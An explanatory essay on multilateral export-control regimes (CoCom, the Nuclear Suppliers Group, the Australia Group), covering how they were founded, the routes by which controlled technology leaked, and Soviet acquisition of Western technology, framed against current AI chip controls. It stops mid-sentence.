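# Technology supplier regimes that began with a few states: CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the case of AI chips

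## What a supplier regime is and what counts as leakage

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common rules for selling sensitive goods and technology and apply them through their national laws. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its West European allies set up in 1949, tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, sets terms for trade in nuclear material and equipment. The Australia Group dates from 1985 and deals with the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. In each regime, a small founding group of states agreed the first rules, and other states were admitted later. Interest in the history of these regimes has revived because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence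 (AI) and negotiated controls with a few allies. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, compares that policy with CoCom's.

### Licences, lists and the second seller

The usual tool of a supplier regime is the export licence, a permit a firm must get from its own government before it ships certain goods or know-how abroad. The regime usually issues no licences. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes the normal arrangement, in which member governments agree on the rules by consensus, each writes them into national law, and national officials decide each application. The group does not check whether those decisions are correct.

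CoCom members' representatives met every week in Paris to consider exceptions, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. An exception was a one-time permission to sell a listed item to a barred destination, and a single objection blocked it. But CoCom was not based on a treaty, and a government that insisted on a sale could declare a national interest and go ahead. This happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

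Each regime also keeps a control list, an agreed list of items that firms may export only with a licence or not at all. Most disputes are over dual-use goods, which have ordinary civilian uses as well as military ones, rather than weapons. Examples include jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers in CoCom's case, and certain valves, pumps and lasers in the nuclear case. List entries usually give technical thresholds, so a firm needs a licence to export the advanced version of a product but not the basic one.

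CoCom graded its industrial list as well. Some items were embargoed, some were subject to quantity limits, and others could be exported to the East if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew and shrank with politics. By one estimate, it had 86 entries in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in 1976.

A state can control exports alone, as the United States often has, but the buyer may then find a foreign supplier. In July 1978, President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. A French firm eventually won the contract, and Carter reversed the refusal the following April. American law calls this problem "foreign availability". *Finding Common Ground*, a 1991 study by the US National Academies, explains that it exists when a non-US source can supply an item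 in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality to make the licence requirement ineffective. A finding of foreign availability can lead the government to drop the control, unless the foreign source agrees to impose one too.

Members of the Australia Group follow a "no undercut" policy, a commitment not to fill an order that another member has turned down (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a government considering a sale that another member has refused consults that member first, because buyers could otherwise "shop around" (Reitmann). Neither practice binds sellers outside the group, so how much a regime can do depends on its coverage, the share of world supply that its members produce.

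### Three regimes with different aims

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had seventeen by 1991. According to the National Academies, it aimed to prevent or delay improvements in the military capabilities of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and of China. It disbanded in 1994.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings in London after India's 1974 nuclear test. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) lists the seven states at the first meetings, including the Soviet Union, CoCom's main target. The group now has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

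The Australia Group first met in Brussels in June 1985, after United Nations investigators found that Iraq was using chemical weapons made partly from materials bought through legitimate trade. Fifteen countries and the European Commission attended, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Today 42 countries and the European Union take part, and all of them require licenses to export 89 precursors, the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, according to the Australia Group's *Activities*.

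| Regime | Purpose | First members | Membership at its widest | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | Prevent or delay military gains from Western technology | United States, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg | 17 states | Soviet Union and its allies; China |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (from 1975) | Keep civil nuclear trade from feeding weapons programmes | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan | 48 states | No named state; buyers who will not accept the conditions |
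| Australia Group (from 1985) | Keep materials and equipment from chemical and, later, biological weapons programmes | 15 countries and the European Commission | 42 countries and the European Union | Weapons programmes in any country |

CoCom was a denial regime, meaning that it kept items from a named or understood target. Whether a sale was allowed depended mostly on who the buyer was, rather than on what the buyer wanted the item for.

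The nuclear rules rest on conditional supply, which means selling an item only to buyers who accept checks on its use. Their legal basis is Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Parties to the treaty promise not to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, which are inspections and monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has gone further than the treaty article by requiring full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material and plants in the buying country as well as the item sold. The buyer must also promise to protect the item physically, not to use it for explosives, and to pass it on to third countries only on the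 same terms.

Stewart found in British archives that French officials had told their partners in 1975 they wanted no "CoCom-like regime" for nuclear technology. The difference between the nuclear group and CoCom has since narrowed a little. For dual-use goods, the nuclear group sets no fixed conditions, and each government judges the risk that a buyer will misuse or divert the item.

The Australia Group tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons, which international law forbids to everyone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed their use in war, and later treaties ban making and stockpiling them, so no government can claim a lawful need for nerve gas. But many factories need the chemicals used to make it, so members allow sales by default. They refuse an export only where they have a particular concern about diversion to weapons, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, an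 overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Refusals are rare in modern export control as a whole. In 2022 export controls of all kinds covered 2% of the European Union's exports, and governments blocked 0.04%, by Reitmann's figures.

### Five routes of leakage

Leakage occurs when controlled capability reaches those the regime meant to keep it from, or escapes the conditions attached to it, by any route. What counts as leakage depends on the regime. Suppose a firm sells an industrial pump of a grade on all three control lists, and the pump ends up in a chemical works abroad. Under CoCom, this was leakage as soon as the pump entered the Soviet bloc, whatever the works produced. For the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is leakage only if someone moves the pump to a nuclear plant that inspectors cannot see. For the Australia Group, it is leakage only if the works makes poison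 gas or supplies someone who does.

The damage from a leak also differs between regimes. Leaks through CoCom reduced the West's lead, usually by a little more with each machine. Nuclear leakage is closer to a threshold, because one reactor can supply enough plutonium for a device, as a Canadian-supplied reactor with no safeguards attached did for India's 1974 device. A chemical weapons programme uses up the precursors it buys and has to buy more, which gives exporters another chance to notice. They lose that chance once the programme has its own plant for making precursors.

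Capability can leak in five ways. The first is through sales that the members themselves permit. In 1977 CoCom governments submitted 1,087 requests for exceptions; the committee approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were pending or withdrawn. The nuclear rules also allow exceptions, one for exports essential to a reactor's safety and one for supply agreements older than the 1992 requirement. Permitted sales count as leakage, even though the members presumably thought them harmless, because the buyer still gets the technology. Leaving them out would make a regime look tighter the more freely it granted exceptions.

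Technology also leaks through smuggling and theft. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) distinguishes espionage, the covert collection of classified information, from diversion, the illegal shipment of unclassified goods to users no government has approved. In one case of diversion, Richard Mueller, a West German, supplied the Soviet Union with computers and microelectronics equipment, and reportedly ran more than 75 firms at one point to disguise the purchases.

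Governments can fight diversion with customs checks or re-export control. Under re-export control, a state claims the right to license the resale abroad of goods that contain its technology or were made with it. For example, under American law a French firm that had bought a licensed American item needed another American licence to resell it abroad. Export controls do very little against espionage, which the 1987 panel considered the most damaging channel of leakage.

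Some goods leak because no list covers them. The seller breaks no law and may not know what the goods are for. Stewart reports that Britain had information as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods for its nuclear programme, and that suppliers then took several years to coordinate controls on particular items. The later remedy is a "catch-all" clause, which lets a government stop an unlisted item if it has reason to believe that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme, so its effectiveness depends on the government's information.

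A buyer can also turn to an outside supplier, a state or firm that can sell the controlled item and is not bound by the regime's rules. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom to preserve their neutrality, but they made some of the goods on its lists. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* calls their cooperation informal and "somewhat unpredictable". By 1990 the problem had spread well beyond Europe. The National Academies noted in 1991 that Soviet buyers could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, unless the machines contained controlled American parts.

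The remaining route is the target's own production. Nothing crosses a border when this happens, but it belongs in the account because the target still gains the capability, and because machinery or know-how leaked by the other routes in one decade can lead to domestic output in the next. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the example of French semiconductor technology sold to Poland, which had probably already helped the Soviet Union to make its own semiconductors.

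### The ungoverned share

Simple arithmetic puts the routes together. Let c be coverage, as a fraction of world supply, and let l be the fraction of members' output that escapes through permitted sales, diversion or gaps in the list. The share of world supply that stays under the rules is then c(1 − l), and the ungoverned share is everything else:

ungoverned share = 1 − c(1 − l) = (1 − c) + cl

The term (1 − c) is the share that outside suppliers and the target itself produce, and cl is the share that members produce but fail to control. With c = 0.9 and l = 0.05, the ungoverned share is 10% plus 4.5%, or 14.5%. If coverage falls to 0.7 and members enforce their rules just as well, the ungoverned share rises to 30% plus 3.5%, or 33.5%.

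A regime with 70% coverage that loses 5% of its members' output would recover only 3.5 percentage points through perfect enforcement. A regime with 90% coverage would have to lose about 26% of its members' output to do as badly. On these numbers, a government with limited diplomatic capacity should try to recruit another large producer before it hires more customs inspectors.

This calculation has three limits. It holds c fixed, but a ban gives outsiders and the target a reason to expand production, so the regime itself can reduce coverage. It also counts all units as equally good, although an outsider's product may be a generation behind. Finally, the ungoverned share is larger than what the target will get, because other buyers want those goods too.

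Copying is a bigger omission. A stolen sample barely changes l, yet in principle a buyer who can reproduce it needs no second one. The 1987 panel of the National Academies doubted that this worked often. It argued that the ability to copy products such as dense semiconductor chips depends far more on the factory and its processes than on anything visible in the device. Even with every detail in hand, American firms setting up plants abroad needed great care and considerable time to duplicate their own products. The panel concluded that losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", machines that make other machines or parts in quantity, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, a handful of which can matter more than a warehouse of bearings.

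Other uses require large quantities. A plant that enriches uranium for weapons typically needs thousands of centrifuges, and a few smuggled ones are not enough to run it. Judging leakage for these uses requires converting the ungoverned percentage into a number of units. If the world makes a million units of an item a year, an ungoverned share of 14.5% is 145,000 units. The regime would barely hinder a buyer who needs 5,000 of them, but a buyer who needs half a million could not get them in a year even by buying every ungoverned unit.

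## Who founded each regime and why the first group was small

### CoCom's beginnings in Paris

The United States restricted its own exports to the Soviet bloc before it had any partners. In December 1947 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, called for controls on goods that were scarce at home or would add to the bloc's military potential. The Department of Commerce began licensing exports to Europe on 1 March 1948. Later that month the cabinet decided to seek matching controls from Western Europe and Canada because they were the main alternative sources of the same goods.

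The Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret draft study for a review of American policy, describes what followed. From August 1948 the officials who ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, approached Western European governments one at a time. Early in 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list, based on the American ones but much shorter. American officials spent that summer discussing the differences with the British, the French and the Dutch, and by then they had concluded that separate talks would not be enough. In October six governments met informally in Paris and called themselves the Consultative Group: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium. Denmark and Norway sent observers to the next meeting, in November 1949, when the group decided to become permanent.

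The November understanding was probably unwritten. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes it as most likely a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules that the members adopted unanimously. CoCom was to be the working committee under the Consultative Group, which set broad policy and soon stopped meeting. CoCom's starting date is also uncertain. It is usually given as 1 January 1950, with Luxembourg as the seventh member, but according to the Commerce study, the governments only agreed to create the committee that January, and it first met in February.

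The unanimity rule applied to additions to the control list as well as to exceptions, so any one government could block a new item. Members could still impose stricter controls at home, as the United States always did.

The founders kept all this secret, largely for the sake of the European members. Several governments doubted that the embargo was legal, and others were following neutral policies that membership seemed to threaten. Some observers later suggested that publicity would have forced a few members to leave because of pressure at home or because the controls conflicted with their own laws. Soviet propagandists were telling businessmen in each country that firms in neighbouring countries faced lighter restrictions, according to *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report to Congress by the Foreign Operations Administration, which ran American foreign aid.

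In October 1949 the American embassy in Moscow proposed a much tougher programme, a coordinated Western effort to wear down Soviet war potential through trade restrictions. Officials in Washington rejected this in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1950). They pointed out that the Soviet Union traded very little by Western standards, had ample resources and scientists of its own, and could hold down living standards to pay for its plans. They called controls "a delaying tactic" that could slow Soviet industrial growth.

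The memorandum also argued that a blockade would oblige the United States to replace the essentials Western Europe bought in the East and find other markets for the goods it sold there, perhaps indefinitely. The officials thought American power to organise joint action was directly proportionate to American ability to pay for the damage to its allies. If the programme became unreasonable, they argued, the allies would not follow, and controls by the United States alone would hurt American firms without doing much harm to the Soviet Union.

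### American aid and the threat to withdraw it

In 1949 the United States could afford to compensate Western Europe for lost trade with Eastern Europe. According to a table in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, US aid to Western Europe that year was about $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe, exports and imports combined, was about $1.8 billion.

| Year | US aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Aid divided by trade |
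|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.4 |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.6 |
| 1953 | $4.1 billion | $1.7 billion | 2.4 |
| 1955 | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | 0.8 |

If anything, the 1949 ratio understates the American advantage, because CoCom barred only part of the trade. The later figures are weaker evidence of that advantage, because the aid was all economic in 1949 but more than three-quarters military by 1955. The United States was arming these countries for its own defence as well as theirs, so a threat to stop would also have been a threat to its own security.

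American officials disagreed about how openly to use this leverage. In September 1950 the Department of Commerce planned to withhold certain American goods from Western Europe unless each government promised that it was not exporting the same items to the Soviet bloc. The State Department objected in a paper that the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated that October (Lay (1950), in *East-West Trade*). The paper gave three reasons why coercion would fail. Governments would not enforce an imposed agreement vigorously, particularly on goods in transit, where control depended on willing cooperation. They would also be less inclined to help bring Sweden and Switzerland into line. And withholding American goods would not stop European firms from selling what they made themselves.

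The State Department proposed harsher treatment for the two neutrals, Sweden and Switzerland. CoCom's members would stop licensing exports of embargoed items to either country unless it promised that neither the items nor embargoed goods made from them would go on to the Soviet bloc. If the other members refused, the United States would do this alone. Members could put some pressure on an outside supplier by withholding their own exports, at least if that supplier depended on imports.

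Congress took the harder line with the allies as well. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of October 1951, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, an Alabama congressman, ordered an end to all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let listed goods go to the Soviet bloc. The president had to end aid if the goods were arms or nuclear materials. For other listed goods, he could continue the aid if stopping it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States" and he explained his decision to Congress.

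Presidents granted waivers and never imposed the penalty. On 1 August 1953 President Eisenhower told Congress that aid would continue to France, West Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, all of which had allowed shipments of listed goods. The Foreign Operations Administration valued the listed goods that aid recipients had knowingly let through in 1952 and 1953 at about $15 million, a small sum compared with the $2.7 billion of exports of every kind from non-communist countries to the bloc. Firms had signed the contracts for 74% of the $15 million before the American list took effect in January 1952, so about $4 million was new business over the two years. These figures exclude smuggled goods and goods that the United States wanted to embargo but had left off the Battle Act list.

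It is unclear whether the threat of losing aid restrained allies. They may have feared it, or they may have had little to fear because the White House was unwilling to punish them. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* leaves the question open. The public statements favour the second explanation. In December 1953 Eisenhower warned that if the United States began coercing other free nations, its conduct would be that of "the imperialist rather than of the leader". CoCom also helped him avoid a confrontation, since an exception agreed in Paris gave him grounds for a waiver.

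There is better evidence that aid worked as an inducement. According to the Department of Commerce, Marshall Plan money made it easier for the Europeans to adhere to American policy and subdued their commercial interests, though these returned as European industry recovered and manufacturers looked for customers. The United States had less trade to lose by being strict, since its exports to Eastern Europe fell from about $340 million in 1947 to $6 million in 1954. American officials also did most of the work in Paris and submitted most of the proposals for new controls, while many members kept no comparable delegation there and spoke up mainly when their own trade was at stake.

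### The Indian test and the French problem

By the 1970s the United States could no longer buy agreement in this way, and the next group of exporters it tried to organise had to include a country that disliked the idea. On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 opened civil nuclear technology to trade. The reactor was under no safeguards, partly because Canada and India had agreed on the transfer before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed. The United States had supplied heavy water, which allowed the reactor to run on natural uranium. In June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

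The Zangger Committee, named after the Swiss professor who set it up in 1971, had already worked out what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of exporters. It produced a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers a demand for safeguards. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the later group took over and elaborated the committee's three conditions of supply: no explosive use, international safeguards, and the same terms for any re-export.

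The committee could bind only states that accepted the treaty, and France had refused to sign. In March 1974, two months before India's test, a US interagency committee warned that other suppliers might ignore the Zangger rules if they thought France would undercut them by selling the same items, without safeguards, to countries outside the treaty. The treaty article behind the Zangger list also covered only materials and equipment, not technology as such. The list therefore left out know-how for the two routes to the explosive material for a bomb: enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

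Extending the committee's work would not have solved the French problem. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that France found the Zangger approach unacceptable because it was explicitly linked to the treaty, and that wording which did not mention the treaty might have been wiser. The archives that Stewart used also record an earlier failure. In the 1960s, after India began looking for a power reactor, the United States organised a Western Suppliers Group, but France insisted on deciding each sale case by case.

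### Kissinger's choice of seven

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reconstructs the decision from American files. Kissinger and his staff agreed in principle on 12 July 1974 that something could be done. A memorandum of 31 July recommended that he approach the main exporters at a high level, with talks with France as the most urgent step. Stewart dates the idea of a suppliers' meeting to that day, but the transcript of the meeting at which Kissinger gave the go-ahead is dated 2 August.

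He partly wanted other countries to share the burden. He told his staff that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so he did not want his country to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote." He wanted to approach Moscow and Paris first.

Later that month Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a well-publicised conference of many states and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial countries. He chose the smaller meeting, apparently because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus. The United States then invited the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

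The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but Kissinger and his advisers assumed it should take part from the outset because it could become one, had co-sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had followed the treaty's norms in its own nuclear dealings. They worried more about whether it would agree to be the only communist state among American allies, so they described the first group as the "nucleus" of a larger one that could include Soviet allies. By 21 December the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Canada had all agreed to attend.

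France had not replied. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan was unlikely to join without France. A French refusal could therefore have kept out three of the group's seven members. It would also have left West Germany outside just as American officials were growing alarmed at the loose safeguards it proposed for a sale of nuclear technology to Brazil.

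France objected to joining the group as well as to its rules. French officials feared that they would look like members of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that the others would isolate them and press them to accept policies they disliked. But France also had reasons to take part. American advisers thought it would not want new nuclear powers to diminish its own standing, or new enrichment plants to compete with those it had invested in. France also depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. When President Ford raised proliferation with President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in December 1974, Giscard was more worried about it than Washington realised.

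France eventually set three terms: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. Kissinger accepted all three in April 1975, days before the suppliers first met in London on the 25th. When French officials remarked that the result would be the lowest common denominator, George Vest, the American official handling the talks, replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

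The Americans had sent out five proposed principles with their invitations:

- States without nuclear weapons would receive nuclear supplies only under agreements limiting them to peaceful uses.
- International safeguards would cover whatever a supplier sold, and any nuclear material produced with it.
- Suppliers would show special restraint over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing technology.
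- Buyers would have to protect nuclear materials and plants physically.
- Suppliers might set stringent conditions for sales to regions where the exports would increase the risk of conflict.

France did not fully accept them, and the dispute over full-scope safeguards began before the first meeting. But meeting France's terms also brought in West Germany and Japan, and a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect on coverage. If the four suppliers willing to proceed without France made 60% of the world's nuclear exports and let 2% of their output escape the rules, they would have governed 0.6 × 0.98, or about 59%, of world supply. If all seven suppliers together made 95% of exports, and old contracts and weak rules let 20% of their output escape, the group would have governed 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

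The percentages make the bargain look better than it was, because a single uninspected plant may be enough for a weapons programme. The contracts that France's second condition protected included the sale of a French reprocessing plant to Pakistan. The founders left that sale and West Germany's deal with Brazil to talks between the governments concerned.

### Chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war

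The Australia Group began after a United Nations investigation embarrassed Western governments. Early in 1984 a team sent by the secretary-general found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation identifies them as nerve agents and sulfur mustard, the blistering agent also called mustard gas. The investigation also revealed, as Brockmann notes, that Iraq had obtained precursors, equipment and materials from several Western states.

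In April 1984 several governments responded by requiring licences for exports of certain chemicals. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, they wanted to answer a clear violation of the Geneva Protocol and to make sure that their own industries were not helping other states to acquire chemical weapons, even inadvertently. Each government acted separately, so the controls differed in which chemicals they covered and how officials applied them. A chemical that needed a licence in one country might not need one in another. The governments soon saw signs that buyers were trying to get round the rules.

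In April 1985, Australia proposed a meeting to the countries that had already introduced export licensing. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* puts their number at fifteen, each of which had set its controls independently. Fifteen countries met in Brussels in June to compare their existing measures and bring them closer together. They already accepted that exports needed controlling, and they agreed that the process was worth continuing.

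The Australia Group's first members took on no legally binding obligations. Their controls had to be practical and cheap to run, and were not to impede normal trade. The group could not draw its members from an existing treaty against possessing chemical weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in 1993. This spared Australia the difficulty that the Zangger Committee had with France, since joining the group did not commit any state to a treaty it had already rejected.

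Australia still provides the permanent chair and secretariat, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025). Brockmann sees a risk in this because the work and expense fall on one country, and the others may leave it to set the agenda.

Choosing members that already have export controls makes agreement at the first meeting easier, but it leaves out the exporters that matter most to a determined buyer, those with no controls. The founders seem to have understood this quickly. From early 1986, individual members were consulting other supplier countries one at a time to encourage them to adopt similar licensing.

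### Rivals inside and outside the room

CoCom could not have included the Soviet Union, because its purpose was to preserve a Western lead over the Soviet bloc. Any rule that Moscow would have accepted would have defeated that purpose. The nuclear suppliers were setting conditions for sales to other countries, so the United States and the Soviet Union could want the same rule despite their rivalry. Both had reason to fear new nuclear states.

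The rules also required very little of states that already had nuclear weapons. The guidelines the seven negotiated in 1975 applied only to exports to states without them. One of Britain's aims in the negotiations that summer was to keep its status as a nuclear-weapon state unchanged, and Stewart thinks the other weapon states probably set similar conditions. Four of the seven founders had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could join without limiting its own weapons programme, so its membership is weak evidence that a rival will accept controls on itself.

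The Australia Group did not include the Soviet Union, though it was not aimed at it, and it is still the only current multilateral export control regime without Russia. Its founders were like-minded governments that had each reached the same conclusion about Iraq. This may help explain how it could begin with fifteen countries when CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group each began with seven.

All three groups work by consensus, so every founder has a veto. If each member accepts a given proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, seven members would all agree 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and fifteen only 21% of the time. If the fifteen are so like-minded that each accepts with probability 0.98, they would all agree 74% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, as West Germany's dependence on the French decision showed. But the calculation suggests why Kissinger,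 with the Soviet Union and a reluctant France on his list, wanted a small group, and why Australia could work with a larger one.

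## What reached the Soviet bloc despite CoCom

### Sales the committee approved

Every CoCom member could veto an exception, but vetoes were rare. A firm applied to its own government, which passed the request to the other members, who had eighteen days to decide. If they missed that deadline, they automatically got two more weeks, and the requesting government could then allow further extensions of a week at a time.

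The United States missed these deadlines more often than anyone else. Officials from five departments, advised by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had to agree on each request from an ally, and referred disagreements to more senior committees. They considered the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the buyer could get the item outside CoCom. When Congress's auditors examined 76 allied requests from 1977, they found that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed. Some foreign governments and businessmen suspected the United States of holding up their sales to help American competitors.

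Despite the delays, most requests succeeded, as figures from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* show.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | $214 million |

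The approved value had been only $11 million in 1967. Inflation explains part of the increase, and approval did not guarantee a sale. The study left four proposed computer deals from 1973 to 1975 out of its computer figures because they were so large, and none of them went ahead.

CoCom refused 0.9% of requests in 1974 and 2.9% in 1977. These rates probably make the committee look more lenient than it was, because a government could withdraw a request that was likely to fail, and firms had little reason to submit hopeless ones. In 1976 governments withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the value of all the exceptions CoCom approved that year.

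The United States made about two in five of the requests in these four years, and nearly half of the exceptions CoCom approved between 1971 and 1975 were American. It also objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977, while CoCom refused no American requests in any of the four years. Although the United States was the strictest member, it asked for so many exceptions partly because it led in computers. Many entries on the embargo list covered computers, and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. Approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, well over half the value of all exceptions that year.

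*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the number of exceptions in the 1970s in "the thousands annually". This appears to be too high, though CoCom did approve thousands over the decade. The busiest year in the table is 1975, with 1,646 approvals. CoCom approved 4,423 exceptions from 1971 to 1975, or about 885 a year, and 1,035 in 1978.

These figures leave out sales that governments never submitted to CoCom. Governments seldom overrode a refusal by declaring a national interest. Far more often, they decided that a difficult case did not need CoCom's approval, or settled it privately with other governments at a high level. Britain did the latter when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

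In 1976 an American toolmaker, the Cyril Bath Company, lost a sale of ten metal-shaping presses to the Soviet Union, even though French exporters were already supplying similar ones. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) recounts that the American government first refused to allow the sale because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because of the French exports. Investigators found that the French exporters had never asked for CoCom's approval. CoCom then rejected the American request because France would not admit to having supplied comparable machines.

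### Ball-bearing grinders and a truck factory

The dollar value of an exception is a poor guide to its military importance. In 1972 the Nixon administration allowed an American firm, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which missile guidance systems need. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a few machines were enough to supply Soviet missile designers with all the high-quality bearings they needed. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would eventually have developed this capability itself, so the sale saved it time.

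It is less clear how much the grinders improved Soviet missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes an improvement in guidance as likely, but the sale became a political controversy and records of the decision were sparse. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the licences about ten years later. Its report, *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries*, says that some of the people involved in the older cases were unavailable and others remembered them imperfectly.

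A much larger transfer involved equipment that Western governments had considered harmless. Over about seven years the Soviet Union imported more than $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment for its Kama truck plant, about seven times the value of all the exceptions CoCom approved in 1977. By 1981 the plant was making trucks to military specifications, and Soviet forces were using large numbers of Kama trucks in Afghanistan. The CIA concluded that the West could seldom rely on Soviet assurances of civilian use, because dual-use technology often went to military industries first.

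### What the Soviet collectors wanted and what they got

The CIA believed that the vast majority of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union obtained came through illegal trade and espionage. Much of the detail comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which describes two Soviet programmes, one to acquire samples and documents and the other to equip factories.

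The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production, ran the programme to collect foreign samples and documents. Designers in twelve defence industries told the commission which foreign machine, component or document they wanted. The commission turned each approved request into a "requirement" with a priority and a spending limit, then assigned it to one or more collecting agencies. These included the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), East European intelligence services and the Soviet trade ministry. In the early 1980s, the Soviet electronics industry asked for a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design.

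The commission had about half a billion roubles a year, which the Pentagon equated to $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the collectors met about a third of them at least in part. Between 1976 and 1980 they fully met more than 3,500 in total, or about 700 a year. Despite these successes, the number of requirements grew by about 15% a year.

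Each year Soviet collectors brought in between 6,000 and 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents. Soviet military researchers used about half the hardware and a fifth of the documents. About 90% of the documents were unclassified. NASA and its contractors were the most important source of unclassified aerospace papers, and Soviet engineers used these papers in building a space shuttle much like the American one. CoCom's controls on goods could not stop collectors from ordering published reports.

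The Pentagon estimated that 76% of the acquisitions the Soviets valued highly had probably been subject to export controls, secrecy rules or some other Western government control. This was a small group. Soviet officials put only 5% to 10% of the requirements they had met in the most significant category, or between 175 and 350 requirements for 1976 to 1980. If each had brought in one item, 76% would be between 130 and 270 controlled items in five years. The real count could be much higher, because a single requirement could produce many documents. An unknown share of these items were military secrets that spies took directly from defence contractors and that an export licence would never have covered.

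William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, sold secrets to Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. According to the CIA, a Hughes engineer arrested in late 1981 had dealt with a suspected intelligence officer who worked for a Polish-owned company chartered in Illinois. Such companies could legally buy controlled American equipment and study it in the United States. They broke export law only if they sent the equipment or its technical data abroad without a licence. The CIA counted about thirty companies in the United States owned by communist states.

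The trade diversion programme bought dual-use equipment in bulk for Soviet production lines. The trade ministry and the intelligence services often hired Western businessmen to arrange the purchases. They usually agreed the deal in Moscow, where Western police could not watch, and paid by letter of credit. The businessmen then set up front companies, bought the goods, arranged shipping and storage, and sometimes had the machines installed and serviced. Soviet officials ran little risk because they had hardly any contact with the operation once it began. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions.

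Factories for making chips were a priority. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western microelectronics manufacturing equipment, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished circuits. In one year of the early 1970s its illegal purchases included:

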